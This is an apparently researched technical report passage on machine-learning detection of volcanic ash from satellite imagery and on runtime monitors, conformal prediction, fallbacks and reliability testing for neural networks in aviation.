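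Other materials hide or imitate the ash signal. Ice crystals often form on ash particles, and the ice's positive difference can cancel the ash's negative one. Water vapour above a low ash cloud has a similar effect, and a thick ordinary cloud above the ash blocks the view entirely. Ash particles larger than about 5 micrometres do not produce the negative difference. Desert dust and some sandy ground do, which causes false alarms.

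Specialists have responded by adding channels, adjusting thresholds for humidity, and searching for sulphur dioxide (SO₂), a gas volcanoes often emit with ash. But winds at different heights can separate the two, and Piontek and colleagues cite cases in which the search for SO₂ missed more than 80 percent of the ash. A neural network can combine many such clues without fixed thresholds if it has correctly labelled examples to learn from.

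### Networks trained on simulated ash

Nobody knows exactly how much ash lay beneath each satellite pixel in past eruptions. Bugliaro, Piontek and colleagues (2022), in *VADUGS*, therefore trained a network on simulated satellite measurements. They took weather profiles from a forecasting model, added a uniform ash layer at a random height and calculated what SEVIRI, the imager on Europe's Meteosat Second Generation satellites, would measure. SEVIRI takes a picture every 15 minutes, and its pixels are 3 kilometres wide at best.

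The training set contained about 40 million simulated samples, about 965,000 of them with ash. For each pixel, the network estimates the mass of ash above a square metre of ground and the height of the cloud top. The researchers count a pixel as ash if the estimated mass exceeds 0.1 grams per square metre and the difference between the two channels is −0.6 K or lower. The low, thin ash in the table above would not meet the second condition.

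On separate simulated data, VADUGS had a probability of detection of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. Without the −0.6 K condition, these were 0.92 and 0.08. The probability of detection excludes the hardest cases, because the researchers set the ash to zero in training samples that lacked the usual infrared signature and filtered the test data in a similar way. Ash completely hidden by ice therefore did not count as missed.

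Piontek and colleagues, most of them at DLR, as Bugliaro is, developed a successor called VACOS. VADUGS had used the optical properties of ash from one volcano, Iceland's Eyjafjallajökull. VACOS uses many types of ash and four separate networks, one of which classifies each pixel. In the paper's second part, on validation, Piontek and colleagues (2021) tested it on simulated data and on real eruptions:

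| Test | Share of ash found | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| VADUGS, simulated data | 84% | 5% |
| VACOS classifier, simulated data | 98.6% | 0.008% |
| VACOS classifier, against satellite lidar in 2011 | About 60% | Not measured |
| VACOS mass estimate, against the same lidar | 65–75% | Not measured |
| VACOS mass estimate, against computer models of the 2010 eruption | Nearly 90% | 2–3% |

The lidar, which measures clouds with laser pulses, crossed ash from the Chilean volcano Puyehue-Cordón Caulle six times in June 2011. The classifier that had found almost all the simulated ash missed about 40 percent of the ash the lidar detected, often classifying thin ash as ordinary cloud. The sample is small, however, since all six crossings were of one ash cloud over one ocean.

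The figure of nearly 90 percent comes from the Eyjafjallajökull eruption and is based on a looser test. It covers only areas where the models predicted at least 0.2 grams of ash per square metre, and a detection counts as correct if it lies within 100 kilometres of the predicted ash. The models are also uncertain because they depend on estimates of how much ash the volcano released.

Simulated and real results also differed when clouds were present. In the simulations, VACOS found ash in nearly all pixels with ordinary cloud below the ash, and in about 85 percent of those with cloud above it. But two of the real lidar crossings had thin ice cloud below the ash, and there the estimated amount of ash fell to zero in places. Piontek and colleagues recommend always viewing the results alongside a separate map of ice clouds.

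On 17 May 2010, two research aircraft measured the same Eyjafjallajökull ash cloud over the North Sea. VACOS broadly matched their measurements, but VADUGS strongly underestimated the ash's mass and height, even though its developers had designed it for this eruption. For the Chilean ash, however, VADUGS overestimated the mass and detected slightly more of the ash than VACOS did.

### The 2026 Etna study

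In *Leveraging machine learning techniques and SEVIRI data to detect volcanic clouds*, Naranjo, Guerrieri and colleagues (2026) trained a network on real images instead. They chose Mount Etna in Sicily because it erupted dozens of times between December 2020 and February 2022, mostly producing clouds of mixed ash, ice and SO₂. Many of these clouds contained more ice than ash, which makes them especially hard to detect with the two-channel method.

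Experts outlined the volcanic cloud by hand in 1,259 images from 49 eruptions. The outlines contained 0.3 percent of the pixels. The researchers kept all of these and a random selection of the others, for a total of 2.2 million, half of them volcanic. For each pixel, the network receives the brightness temperatures in seven infrared channels and six differences between channels. It has three hidden layers of 60 neurons each.

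Naranjo and colleagues tested their chosen settings on a random fifth of the pixels, and the network found 91.3 percent of the volcanic ones. Neighbouring pixels from one image could fall on both sides of this split, so the test has the leakage problem described earlier. The researchers also held back three whole eruptions, which make a much better test.

The network's output is a probability, and the researchers count a pixel as volcanic if it exceeds 0.8. This probability is valid for data that are half volcanic. A value of 0.8 there means odds of 4 to 1. In the original images, where 0.3 percent of pixels are volcanic, the same evidence gives odds of

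4 × 0.003/0.997 ≈ 0.012,

or a probability of about 1.2 percent. Many flagged pixels score well above 0.8, but the calculation helps explain why the researchers needed another step to remove false detections.

That step follows the cloud from one image to the next. It starts when the network flags pixels within 25 kilometres of Etna. In each later image it keeps only the flagged pixels inside a circle, which it centres on the cloud's last position and widens by 9 to 15 kilometres, about as far as the wind can carry ash in 15 minutes. A filter then removes scattered pixels. The results for the three eruptions were:

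| Eruption | Volcanic pixels found | Share of detections that were wrong | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–23 February 2021 | 66.0% | 7.7% | 82.9% |
| 4 March 2021 | 48.5% | 4.0% | 74.2% |
| 4 August 2024 | 84.2% | 21.9% | 92.0% |

Balanced accuracy averages the percentage of volcanic pixels classified correctly and the percentage of non-volcanic pixels classified correctly, so guessing would score 50 percent. The two-channel method reached 54.0 percent at best, and the network without tracking reached 71.8 percent. Much of the improvement therefore came from an ordinary algorithm that uses the volcano's position and the wind.

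In the March eruption, the network found nearly all the volcanic pixels at first but missed many later, as the cloud spread and thinned. Naranjo and colleagues found that the total mass of ash, ice and SO₂ inside the network's outline closely matched the mass inside the hand-drawn one. The missed parts contain little material, but Naranjo and colleagues acknowledge that missing them could matter for aviation safety, and the damage to NASA's DC-8 supports their concern.

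The network's highest detection score came from the August 2024 eruption, whose cloud should have been the hardest to detect because it mixed with ordinary clouds. Naranjo and colleagues suggest that the experts could not see where the volcanic cloud ended and so drew a smaller outline, which would have left the network fewer faint pixels to find. The experts also left ambiguous pixels out of the training outlines, so the network may have learned to ignore them.

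The scores do not measure how much of the ash the network found, because a volcanic pixel can contain ash, ice, SO₂ or any mixture. The researchers estimated that a channel at 7.3 micrometres influenced the result most, probably because SO₂ absorbs strongly there and thick volcanic clouds look cold in it. The difference between the 11 and 12 micrometre channels, the classic test for ash, ranked tenth of 13 inputs. Ash that has drifted away from its SO₂ might therefore be much harder for this network to find.

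The tracking has to detect the cloud close to the volcano first, so it would not pick up ash that arrives from another volcano, or a cloud whose beginning the network missed. The circle can also grow without limit during a long eruption, and would eventually include false detections far from the real cloud.

### Other satellites and other volcanoes

In a May 2026 conference paper, *Neural Network–Based Detection of the Etna Volcanic Cloud*, Naranjo, Guerrieri and colleagues applied a network trained on SEVIRI data to SEVIRI's successor, the Flexible Combined Imager on the Meteosat Third Generation satellites. They report that the network identified the cloud from Etna's eruption of 27 December 2025 in data from both instruments, and that the new imager was more sensitive. They give no detection or false-alarm rates, and they tested the network on only one eruption, from the same volcano that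 supplied the training data.

*Global monitoring of volcanic clouds* (Torrisi, Corradino and colleagues, 2026) describes machine learning for American, European and Japanese weather satellites, which together would cover most of the world. The paper doesn't report any scores either. A network trained on Etna may have learned the usual temperatures of the Mediterranean and the chemistry of Etna's clouds. Testing it on an ash-rich eruption in Alaska or Indonesia would show how much it depends on those local conditions. Naranjo and colleagues leave such tests to future work.

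### Why most alarms can be false

Ash is even rarer in satellite pixels than radio interference is on flights, so the false alarms described earlier for interference detectors are a bigger problem for ash detectors. Studies measure these false alarms differently. Bugliaro and colleagues define the false-alarm rate as the share of ash-free pixels that VADUGS wrongly flags, while the 7.7, 4.0 and 21.9 percent in the Etna study are the shares of flagged pixels that were wrongly flagged. A reader who confused the two measures would take VADUGS's 5 percent to mean that 95 percent of its alarms were right.

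Suppose one pixel in 1,000 contains ash. In a million pixels there are then 1,000 with ash, of which VADUGS finds 840, and 999,000 without, of which it flags 5 percent, or 49,950. The share of correct alarms is

840 / (840 + 49,950) ≈ 1.7 percent.

The Etna results for August 2024 imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.2 percent. Twice the balanced accuracy minus the share of volcanic pixels found gives the share of other pixels classified correctly, which is 2 × 92.0 − 84.2 = 99.8 percent. If one pixel in 1,000 contained ash, about 30 percent of the alarms would be right, which is much better than 1.7 percent. The comparison is rough because one figure comes from a simulated test of a single-pixel method and the other from a real test that includes tracking.

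Looking at neighbouring pixels helps because ash clouds usually cover many of them. Suppose a system raises an alarm only if at least five pixels in a block of nine are positive. With VADUGS's figures, and if errors in different pixels were independent, the system would detect about 99 percent of blocks full of ash and raise false alarms on about 0.003 percent of ash-free blocks. If one block in 1,000 contained ash, about 97 percent of alarms would be correct.

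Real errors are correlated, because a patch of desert or an unusual cloud can cause errors in all nine pixels, much as ice can block several probes together. The rule would also discard a narrow plume that covers only three of the nine pixels. The true benefit must therefore be smaller than calculated, and developers would have to measure it on real images.

Eruption reports also help by narrowing the search to an area where ash is more common. If one pixel in ten near an erupting volcano contains ash, 65 percent of VADUGS's alarms there would be right, with no change to the network. But only about 10 percent of the world's volcanoes have ground monitoring, according to an estimate Brotak gives. A system that ignored every alarm without an eruption report could miss a remote eruption, when a satellite warning would be most valuable.

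Human forecasters combine these clues. They can play the images in sequence, check whether a suspicious patch moves with the wind, and compare it with pilot reports. Bugliaro and colleagues similarly followed isolated ash pixels from the 2010 eruption through successive images, and judged that many were thin remnants of the ash cloud and some were false alarms. The German Weather Service has run VADUGS since 2015 and shows the results to its forecasters. If the network misses ash, the forecasters have another source to consult, whereas an automatic route planner might treat the area as clear.

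Researchers disagree about whether a detector should risk missing ash or raising false alarms. Bugliaro and colleagues accepted a lower detection probability so as not to exaggerate the area that aircraft would have to avoid. For VACOS, Piontek and colleagues preferred to detect more ash in case of doubt, for the sake of safety. Airspace closures after the 2010 eruption cost airlines an estimated $1.7 billion, while a missed cloud could cause an aircraft to lose engine power, as KLM 867 did.

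### Forecasting how much ash there is

Nine Volcanic Ash Advisory Centres worldwide track ash clouds and forecast their movement. Their traditional advisories show where the ash is and where it is going, but not how much of it an aircraft would meet there. ICAO expects all the centres to provide quantitative volcanic ash information by late 2027, according to Naranjo and colleagues. The quantitative forecasts give ash concentrations by position, height and time, and the probability of exceeding set levels such as 2 milligrams per cubic metre.

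Airlines could use them to plan for the total ash an engine takes in. At the same speed and thrust, an engine takes in as much ash in one hour at 4 milligrams per cubic metre as in two hours at 2 milligrams. An airline could then accept a short crossing of thin ash that a simple outline would rule out, if the engine manufacturer had shown that the engines tolerate it.

Satellite detectors such as VACOS do not measure concentration directly. They estimate the mass in a whole column of air, and the concentration depends on how thick the layer is:

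concentration = column mass / layer thickness.

A column mass of 1 gram per square metre means an average concentration of 1 milligram per cubic metre if the ash layer is 1,000 metres thick, but 5 milligrams if it is 200 metres thick. VACOS does not estimate the thickness, so forecasters need to get it from lidar, aircraft measurements or a computer model of the eruption.

The VACOS estimates of column mass are also uncertain. Piontek and colleagues compared them with lidar measurements of the Chilean ash. Where the cloud contained at least 0.2 grams per square metre, the typical VACOS error was 45 percent, even after they averaged neighbouring pixels. For thinner ash, the error exceeded 100 percent. The lidar values were also uncertain, by a factor of about two.

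Forecasters can reduce these errors by combining satellite estimates with a transport model, which calculates how wind spreads the ash and how quickly it falls out. They compare the model's ash cloud with the satellite images and adjust the assumed strength and height of the eruption until the two agree better. If a detector misses the thin edges, this correction may still get the total mass nearly right, as the Etna comparison suggests. But the boundary of the forecast cloud could be wrong, and an aircraft routed just outside it could fly through ash that neither the crew nor the weather radar would detect.

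## Can a model tell that its inputs are unreliable?

A learned ash detector classifies every pixel it receives, including pixels from kinds of cloud that were missing from its training data. Most networks similarly produce an output for any input, so engineers have to add a runtime monitor that can reject an input or an output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) reports that EASA's guidance lists the model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation as targets for such a monitor.

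### Why confidence can stay high

The simplest monitor would reject answers in which the network has little confidence. A classifier computes its confidence from raw scores. With two classes and scores z₁ and z₂, its confidence in the first class is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂)).

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that such classifiers almost always become very confident far from their training data. As all the values of an input are multiplied by a growing number t, the units eventually stop switching on or off, and the network acts as a single linear formula. The difference between the class scores then usually grows in proportion to t. With two classes, a difference of 2 gives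 a confidence of 88 percent, and a difference of 10 gives 99.995 percent.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that confidence on images cannot rise without limit, because pixels have a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues also reduced the problem by training networks to have low confidence on inputs unlike the training images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose score exceeds the others on inputs far from the training data. The method's guarantee does not cover unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data.

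That case is harder because a network learns only the differences it needs for its task. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, and its internal values for the two overlapped heavily. A detector for unfamiliar images based on those values scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues argue that using larger models or combining several models does not remove this weakness. Their experiments used everyday photographs, but a runway detector's task likewise does not require it to learn the difference between fog and a dirty lens.

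A network that locates runway corners may have no confidence value. Valentin and colleagues' network divides the image into 256 patches, weights every patch for each corner, and outputs the weighted average of the patch positions. The weights for each corner always add up to 1, so the network always outputs a position. If it found nothing useful and weighted all patches equally, it would place all four corners at the centre of the image.

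### Limits and physical consistency

A check on the runway's shape would catch a network that puts all four corners at the same point. Four corners have eight image coordinates, while the camera's position and orientation have six unknowns, so a runway of known size leaves two spare measurements. The check fails if the network marks a parallel runway of the same size, because those corners have the right shape but give the wrong position. To catch that error, software would have to compare the result with another source, as the air data monitors described earlier compare airspeed with lift and acceleration.

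Range limits are easier to write and verify. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within set limits for a landing approach before an image reaches the runway detector. Of the 12,212 LARD training images used in the study, only about 64 percent passed, which shows how easily a data set can differ from the description of its domain. The images had no weather information, so the monitor could not check for fog or rain.

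A rate limit rejects values that change impossibly fast. It would have caught the spikes on Qantas flight 72, whose computers ran conventional software. A jump from 2.3 to 50.6 degrees between two readings 0.04 seconds apart is a rate of about 1,200 degrees per second. The airspeed reading from the blocked pitot probe in the earlier example rises by only about half a knot per second. An airliner can gain four knots per second on its take-off run, so any limit loose enough for take-off would also accept the false reading.

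### Distance from the training data

Some monitors measure how far an input lies from the training data. Dario and colleagues compute four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. They reject an image if any property is at an extreme of its range in the training data. If each check rejected a different 1 percent of ordinary images, the four together would reject 4 percent.

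Distance says how unusual an input is, which is a different matter from whether it is true. Consider a monitor for approaches on which airspeed is typically 140 knots, give or take 5, and the angle of attack 5 degrees, give or take 1. In a sudden loss of headwind, the aircraft really slows to 125 knots and its angle rises to 9 degrees. If the monitor treats the two quantities separately, the distance in units of normal variation is

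√(((125 − 140)/5)² + ((9 − 5)/1)²) = √(3² + 4²) = 5.

A monitor with a limit of 3 would reject these correct readings just when the aircraft was in danger. If the sensors had instead frozen at 140 knots and 5 degrees, the distance would be zero no matter how slowly the aircraft was flying.

Adjusting the limit cannot both stop the monitor from rejecting wind shear and make it detect frozen sensors. Engineers can add real wind-shear encounters to the reference data so that the monitor accepts them, but a frozen sensor's readings will still look normal. Finding the fault requires either a measurement it does not affect or a check for readings that stay constant over time, since readings in real air always vary.

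Many distance monitors are themselves learned, so they need assurance too. A neural detector would need its own training data, evidence and operational design domain (ODD). For this reason, Christensen and colleagues left neural detectors out of their comparison when they derived an ODD from recorded data.

### Internal signs and disagreement between models

Dario and colleagues distinguish unfamiliar inputs from inputs on which the model fails. A network may handle a strange image correctly and fail on an ordinary one, so a third kind of monitor checks for signs of failure inside the network. They record the network's internal values during correct runway detections in training, and reject a detection whose values fall outside the recorded ranges. They tested this monitor by adding blur, fog, noise and other disturbances to 2,212 synthetic images, at three severity levels. The disturbances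 did not change the aircraft's recorded position, so the range monitor, which relies on that position, could not detect them.

Valentin and colleagues split their network's internal values into 512 recurring patterns. They call a pattern "content" if it behaves similarly in images from two simulators and two satellite sources, and "style" if it varies with the source. For example, runway edges should be content and colour tones should be style. Their monitor uses 34 of the patterns to check whether the network has found enough evidence of a runway. It scored 0.96 on an artificial test set, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen bad image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one 96 percent of the time. That score does not measure how many good images the monitor would reject at a useful threshold. All the sources show good weather, so a pattern that fails in rain could still count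 as content.

Engineers can instead run several models and reject an input when their answers differ. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol et al., 2025) found no clear correlation between the accuracy of two detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, on individual images. This is encouraging because errors are easy to spot by comparison when the models make them on different images. Running both models takes more computing time, since it requires 61.1 billion operations per image, compared with about 15.8 billion for YOLOv5 alone.

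Disagreement among several networks is better evidence that an input is unreliable than agreement is that it is reliable. Networks trained on the same clear-weather pictures could all misread low sun on a wet taxiway in the same way, just as ice can make several airspeed probes agree on a false speed.

### Conformal prediction

None of these scores comes with a stated error rate. Conformal prediction, which Lima Lopes used to set margins for air data, supplies one. Developers freeze the model and collect n examples that it has not seen and whose correct answers they know. They measure the model's error on each example and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If they will accept a share α of misses, they pick the error at position

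k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. That error becomes the margin around every new prediction.

If a network misplaces a runway corner by 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.1, 2.7, 3.5 and 6.0 pixels on nine calibration images, then for 80 percent coverage k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the margin is the eighth-smallest error, 3.5 pixels. The error on a new image is equally likely to take any of the ten places in a ranking of all ten errors, and in eight of those places it is no larger than 3.5. The guarantee therefore needs no assumption about the distribution of the errors or the quality of the network, but a poor network gets a wide margin. A margin of 3.5 pixels may already be too wide for landing, since Valentin and colleagues warn that an error of more than two pixels can shift the computed position by hundreds of metres.

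The argument assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the old and new examples is equally likely. Successive frames from one approach do not meet this condition, because they resemble each other more than they resemble frames from other flights.

The guarantee is also an average over all approaches, so if 5 percent of them take place in rain, a method with 95 percent coverage could fail on every one of those. Very high coverage needs a lot of data, because n calibration examples cannot support a miss rate below 1/(n + 1). A miss rate of one in a billion would take about a billion examples.

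Zouzou and colleagues applied the method to runway detection on LARD images. A later stage of a landing system cuts out the detected box and looks for the runway's corners inside it, so the box has to contain the entire runway. They aimed for this in 70 percent of cases and enlarged the boxes accordingly:

| Detector and type of margin | Boxes containing the whole runway | Average margin per side |
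|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, fixed number of pixels | 77.06% | 8.76 pixels |
| YOLOv5, proportional to box size | 75.88% | 12.18 pixels |
| YOLOv6, fixed number of pixels | 75.73% | 7.03 pixels |
| YOLOv6, proportional to box size | 73.93% | 9.89 pixels |

All four exceeded the target, probably because the researchers made the cautious choice to divide the permitted misses equally among the four sides of the box. Before the enlargement, the detectors scored 96.88 and 98.13 out of 100 on the usual measure of overlap, but only 0.77 and 1.31 when a box also had to contain the whole runway. Enlargement raised the stricter scores to between 52.71 and 56.86. About a quarter of the boxes still cut off part of the runway, so the 70 percent target was suitable for demonstrating the method but not for landing an aircraft.

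Developers can also calibrate a monitor on dangerous cases, which limits missed alarms directly. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) simulated a test manoeuvre in which a pilot pushes the rudder one way and then the other, in aircraft whose exact behaviour is uncertain. They counted a flight as unsafe if sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g. Their monitor predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead and checks whether the predicted state is closer to earlier unsafe flights or to safe ones.

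The alarm was set using 50 unsafe flights, this was repeated with ten data sets, and the alarm was tested on 500 flights. The share of missed warnings stayed below the chosen limit. A simpler alarm based only on the predicted sideways acceleration gave fewer false warnings, which suggests that a known physical limit is better where one exists.

### When the conditions change

Suppose ash scratches the camera window and doubles every error in the runway example. Only four of the nine doubled errors fall within the 3.5-pixel margin, so coverage drops from the guaranteed 80 percent to about 44 percent. The software would still draw the same margin, because the calibration does not adjust for scratched glass. Zouzou and colleagues state that the guarantee depends on calibration data that match the test conditions.

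New weather and radio interference also break this condition. Spoofing is worse, since an attacker can choose signals that produce small apparent errors. Recalibrating in flight would require correct answers for comparison, and the aircraft lacks these if the affected sensor was its best source. Robust versions of the method allow for disturbances up to a stated size but give wider margins. Developers would still have to show that disturbances from ash or interference stay below that size.

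Conformal prediction is therefore useful for measuring ordinary uncertainty inside the ODD, but it cannot show that the aircraft is still within the ODD.

### The cost of false rejection

Dario and colleagues score monitors on the share of dangerous images they reject, the share of dangerous images they let through, and the share of safe images they wrongly reject. The researchers include the last measure, which they call the availability cost, because a monitor that rejected every input would never miss a fault.

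Small rates add up quickly. From 3 nautical miles to 0.08 miles before the aiming point, an approach at 140 knots lasts about 75 seconds. At ten images per second, the monitor judges 750 images. If it wrongly rejects one safe image in 1,000, and the rejections are independent, the chance of at least one during the approach is

1 − 0.999⁷⁵⁰ ≈ 53 percent.

Waiting for five rejections in a row would remove most of these false alarms and delay a real alarm by about half a second. The benefit would be smaller in practice because errors on successive images are correlated, like those on neighbouring ash pixels.

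Frequent rejection also shifts the burden to the fallback, the function or person that takes over. Let p be the probability of a dangerous model output on an approach, m the share of those outputs that the monitor misses, r the share of approaches on which the fallback takes over, and q the probability that the fallback then fails. The total risk is roughly

pm + rq.

With p = 0.001, m = 0.01, r = 0.05 and q = 0.0001, the two terms are 10 and 5 in a million. A more sensitive monitor might halve the missed outputs but triple the use of the fallback to 15 percent. The terms would then be 5 and 15 in a million, raising the total risk from 15 to 20 in a million. Crews may also stop believing a monitor that often gives false alarms, as some have with terrain warnings.

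### Monitor, switch and fallback

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* traces the usual arrangement to the Simplex architecture, in which a high-performance controller normally runs the system and a simpler, verified one takes over when safety is threatened.

The idea has spread to self-driving cars. According to the same 2026 paper, their software may check collision risk and whether a fallback is feasible before it carries out a manoeuvre. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) presents the aviation version as a way to use a complex function that cannot itself reach the required level of assurance. The monitor must then reach that level, and it needs inputs that engineers can trust.

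A taxiing aircraft has an easy fallback when its inputs are unreliable, because it can slow down or stop. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), a network called TaxiNet steers a simulated aircraft along a runway from camera images. Each time a failure detector rejects an image, the aircraft slows down a little, then speeds up again or stops depending on the images that follow. In two examples, the aircraft left the runway with TaxiNet alone but stayed on it with the fallback. The extra checks reduced the system's rate from 33 to 25 cycles per second.

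An aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait, so it needs an escape route planned before a fault occurs. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) simulates a drone that always plans a way to abort its landing and fly into open space. A comparison drone looks for an escape only after the fault, using its last position estimate. The paper concludes that the drone must change its normal flight path to keep an escape available, for example by slowing down earlier.

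The system also needs a rule for when to switch to a recovery controller. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used machine learning to produce this rule, which outperformed one designed by engineers in a flight simulator. But a learned rule needs the same kind of assurance as the model it supervises. In this study, the recovery controller also never handed control back, so a false alarm would have permanently ended normal operation.

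### Safety nets for known functions

For some functions, engineers can correct a network's errors in advance. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* for VerticalCAS, the experimental system described earlier that advises climbs and descents, and for a similar one that advises turns. Both systems start from a large table that gives the correct advice for every point on a grid of possible encounters.

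The researchers trained networks to reproduce the table, tested them at every grid point and stored the correct advice wherever a network was wrong. In operation, the software rounds the current encounter to the nearest grid point and uses the stored correction for that point if there is one. Otherwise, it uses the network's answer. The combination therefore matches the original table at every grid point, although a less accurate network needs more corrections.

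| | Turn advice | Climb and descent advice |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Networks and corrections together | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain table with one byte per grid point | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare their sizes with the 4,096 MiB or more that the full ACAS X collision-avoidance tables need. This comparison overstates the method's memory savings, because the full system covers far more situations and its tables hold a score for each possible piece of advice. The last row, calculated from the number of grid points, shows that a plain list of the final advice would take less memory than either safety net. The researchers estimate that more compact storage would shrink the larger safety net to about 20 MiB. The networks would then save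 some space.

The method works only for functions with a limited number of inputs and a known correct answer for every combination. Each additional input multiplies the number of combinations. The turn system fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full range of conditions would raise the number of points for each network from 53,792 to about 1.2 billion. The method cannot cover camera images, because even a picture of 10 by 10 pixels, each either black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) versions, and nobody has a table of correct answers for them.

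The guarantee does not apply between grid points. The turn system divides bearings into steps of 9 degrees, so rounding can change a bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 13,000 feet, that moves an aircraft's apparent position sideways by about 1,000 feet. A safety net also cannot detect a false input. If a spoofed aircraft broadcasts the wrong position, the system will give the correct advice for that false position.

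### Shared weaknesses and the time to take over

The same false position could mislead a monitor. Dario and colleagues propose using satellite-type and inertial sensors to check whether an aircraft is inside its approach limits, so a spoofed position on the normal path would pass the check. A monitor trained on the same images as the model may also have the same gaps, and one that runs on the same processor can fail at the same time as the model.

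Even partial overlap matters. If a monitor normally misses 1 percent of a model's dangerous errors, but 10 percent of those errors come from glare that blinds both, it misses

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 10.9 percent,

about 11 times as many. Engineers can reduce the overlap with different sensors, separate hardware and a monitor based on physical limits. They have no such remedy for a situation that nobody foresaw, and *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* notes that surprises within the training distribution are especially difficult to monitor.

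Many designs rely on the pilot as the fallback, which works only if the pilot has time to respond. On a normal three-degree approach at 140 knots, an aircraft descends about 12.4 feet per second. An alarm at 1,000 feet leaves about 81 seconds before the aircraft reaches the ground, and one at 100 feet leaves about eight. In that time the pilot has to notice the alarm, work out which instruments are still reliable and start a climb. The 0.25-second warning in Feldman and colleagues' flight-test monitor might be long enough for a prepared test pilot to release the rudder, but not for an airline pilot to diagnose a fault.

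Having more time does not guarantee that a crew will take over successfully. The crew of Air France 447 were at 35,000 feet when conventional software disconnected the autopilot, and they never recognised the stall that followed. A monitor that hands over control should therefore show the crew which measurement it rejected and which ones they can still use. Close to the ground, the aircraft may first have to climb automatically, without relying on the rejected sensor.

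## How much can testing prove about a trained model?

Even with a monitor and a prepared crew, someone has to estimate how often the whole system will fail. The most direct way is to run it for a long time and count the failures.

### Counting failure-free hours

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and one failure does not make another more likely. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is

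P(no failure) = e^(−λt).

Engineers who want to show that the rate is below a target can choose a test so long that a system exactly at the target would have only a 5 percent chance of passing:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

If the system passes, they can claim with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below the target. The table compares the required hours with the flying time of the 1,000-aeroplane fleet from the earlier examples (3 million hours a year):

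| Target rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 9 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5 weeks |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 10 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

If the system fails once during the test, the required total rises from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach a similar result for an observer with no earlier knowledge of the system. After t₀ hours without a failure, the observer should expect another t hours without one with probability t₀/(t₀ + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about a 0.1 percent chance of running for another million. To claim much more than this, the observer must have had good reasons to trust the system before the test.

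### What the calculation assumes

The test has to represent real operation. Three billion hours in clear weather would not test how the model handles icing. Suppose one flight hour in 1,000 involves icing, and a model fails once in a million icing hours. Failures in icing alone would then reach one per billion flight hours, the entire limit for a catastrophic failure. Engineers could test icing separately for 3 million hours, but they would need to know how common it is and how to reproduce it. They would have to do the same for every other rare condition.

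The hours must also be independent. A thousand simulated approaches to one runway that differ only in camera noise provide little more evidence than a single approach.

If 10,000 computers each simulate flight at 100 times real speed, they can produce 3 billion hours in about four months. But the test then depends on the simulator and on the software that judges each answer (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*). Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the simulator omits a condition that would make the model fail once in 100,000 flight hours. This possibility alone adds an expected 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, which is 100 times the target and would not fall with more hours in the same simulator.

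### Retraining and earlier evidence

Failure-free flight hours are evidence only about the version of the model that was flown. If developers retrain a network to correct one error, the training algorithm may change every weight, so the network could fail on images it used to handle correctly. Littlewood and Strigini argued that, for ordinary software too, the only way to be confident that a repair has added no new fault seems to be another long run without failures.

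*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) recommends that a reliability claim name the tested version, the conditions of use and the changes that would require a new assessment. On an aircraft, those changes would include some outside the network, such as a different camera or new software for preparing its images.

Developers would naturally like to reuse the old version's record. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how much it can support. If the old system fails with a known probability p_A each time it has to act, and the assessor has confidence c that the new one is no worse, the new system's expected failure probability before testing could be as high as

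1 − (1 − p_A)c.

For p_A = 0.0001 and c = 0.99, this is about 1 percent, or 100 times the old system's failure probability. Almost all of it comes from the 1 percent chance that the new version is worse, because nothing limits how likely the new version would be to fail in that case.

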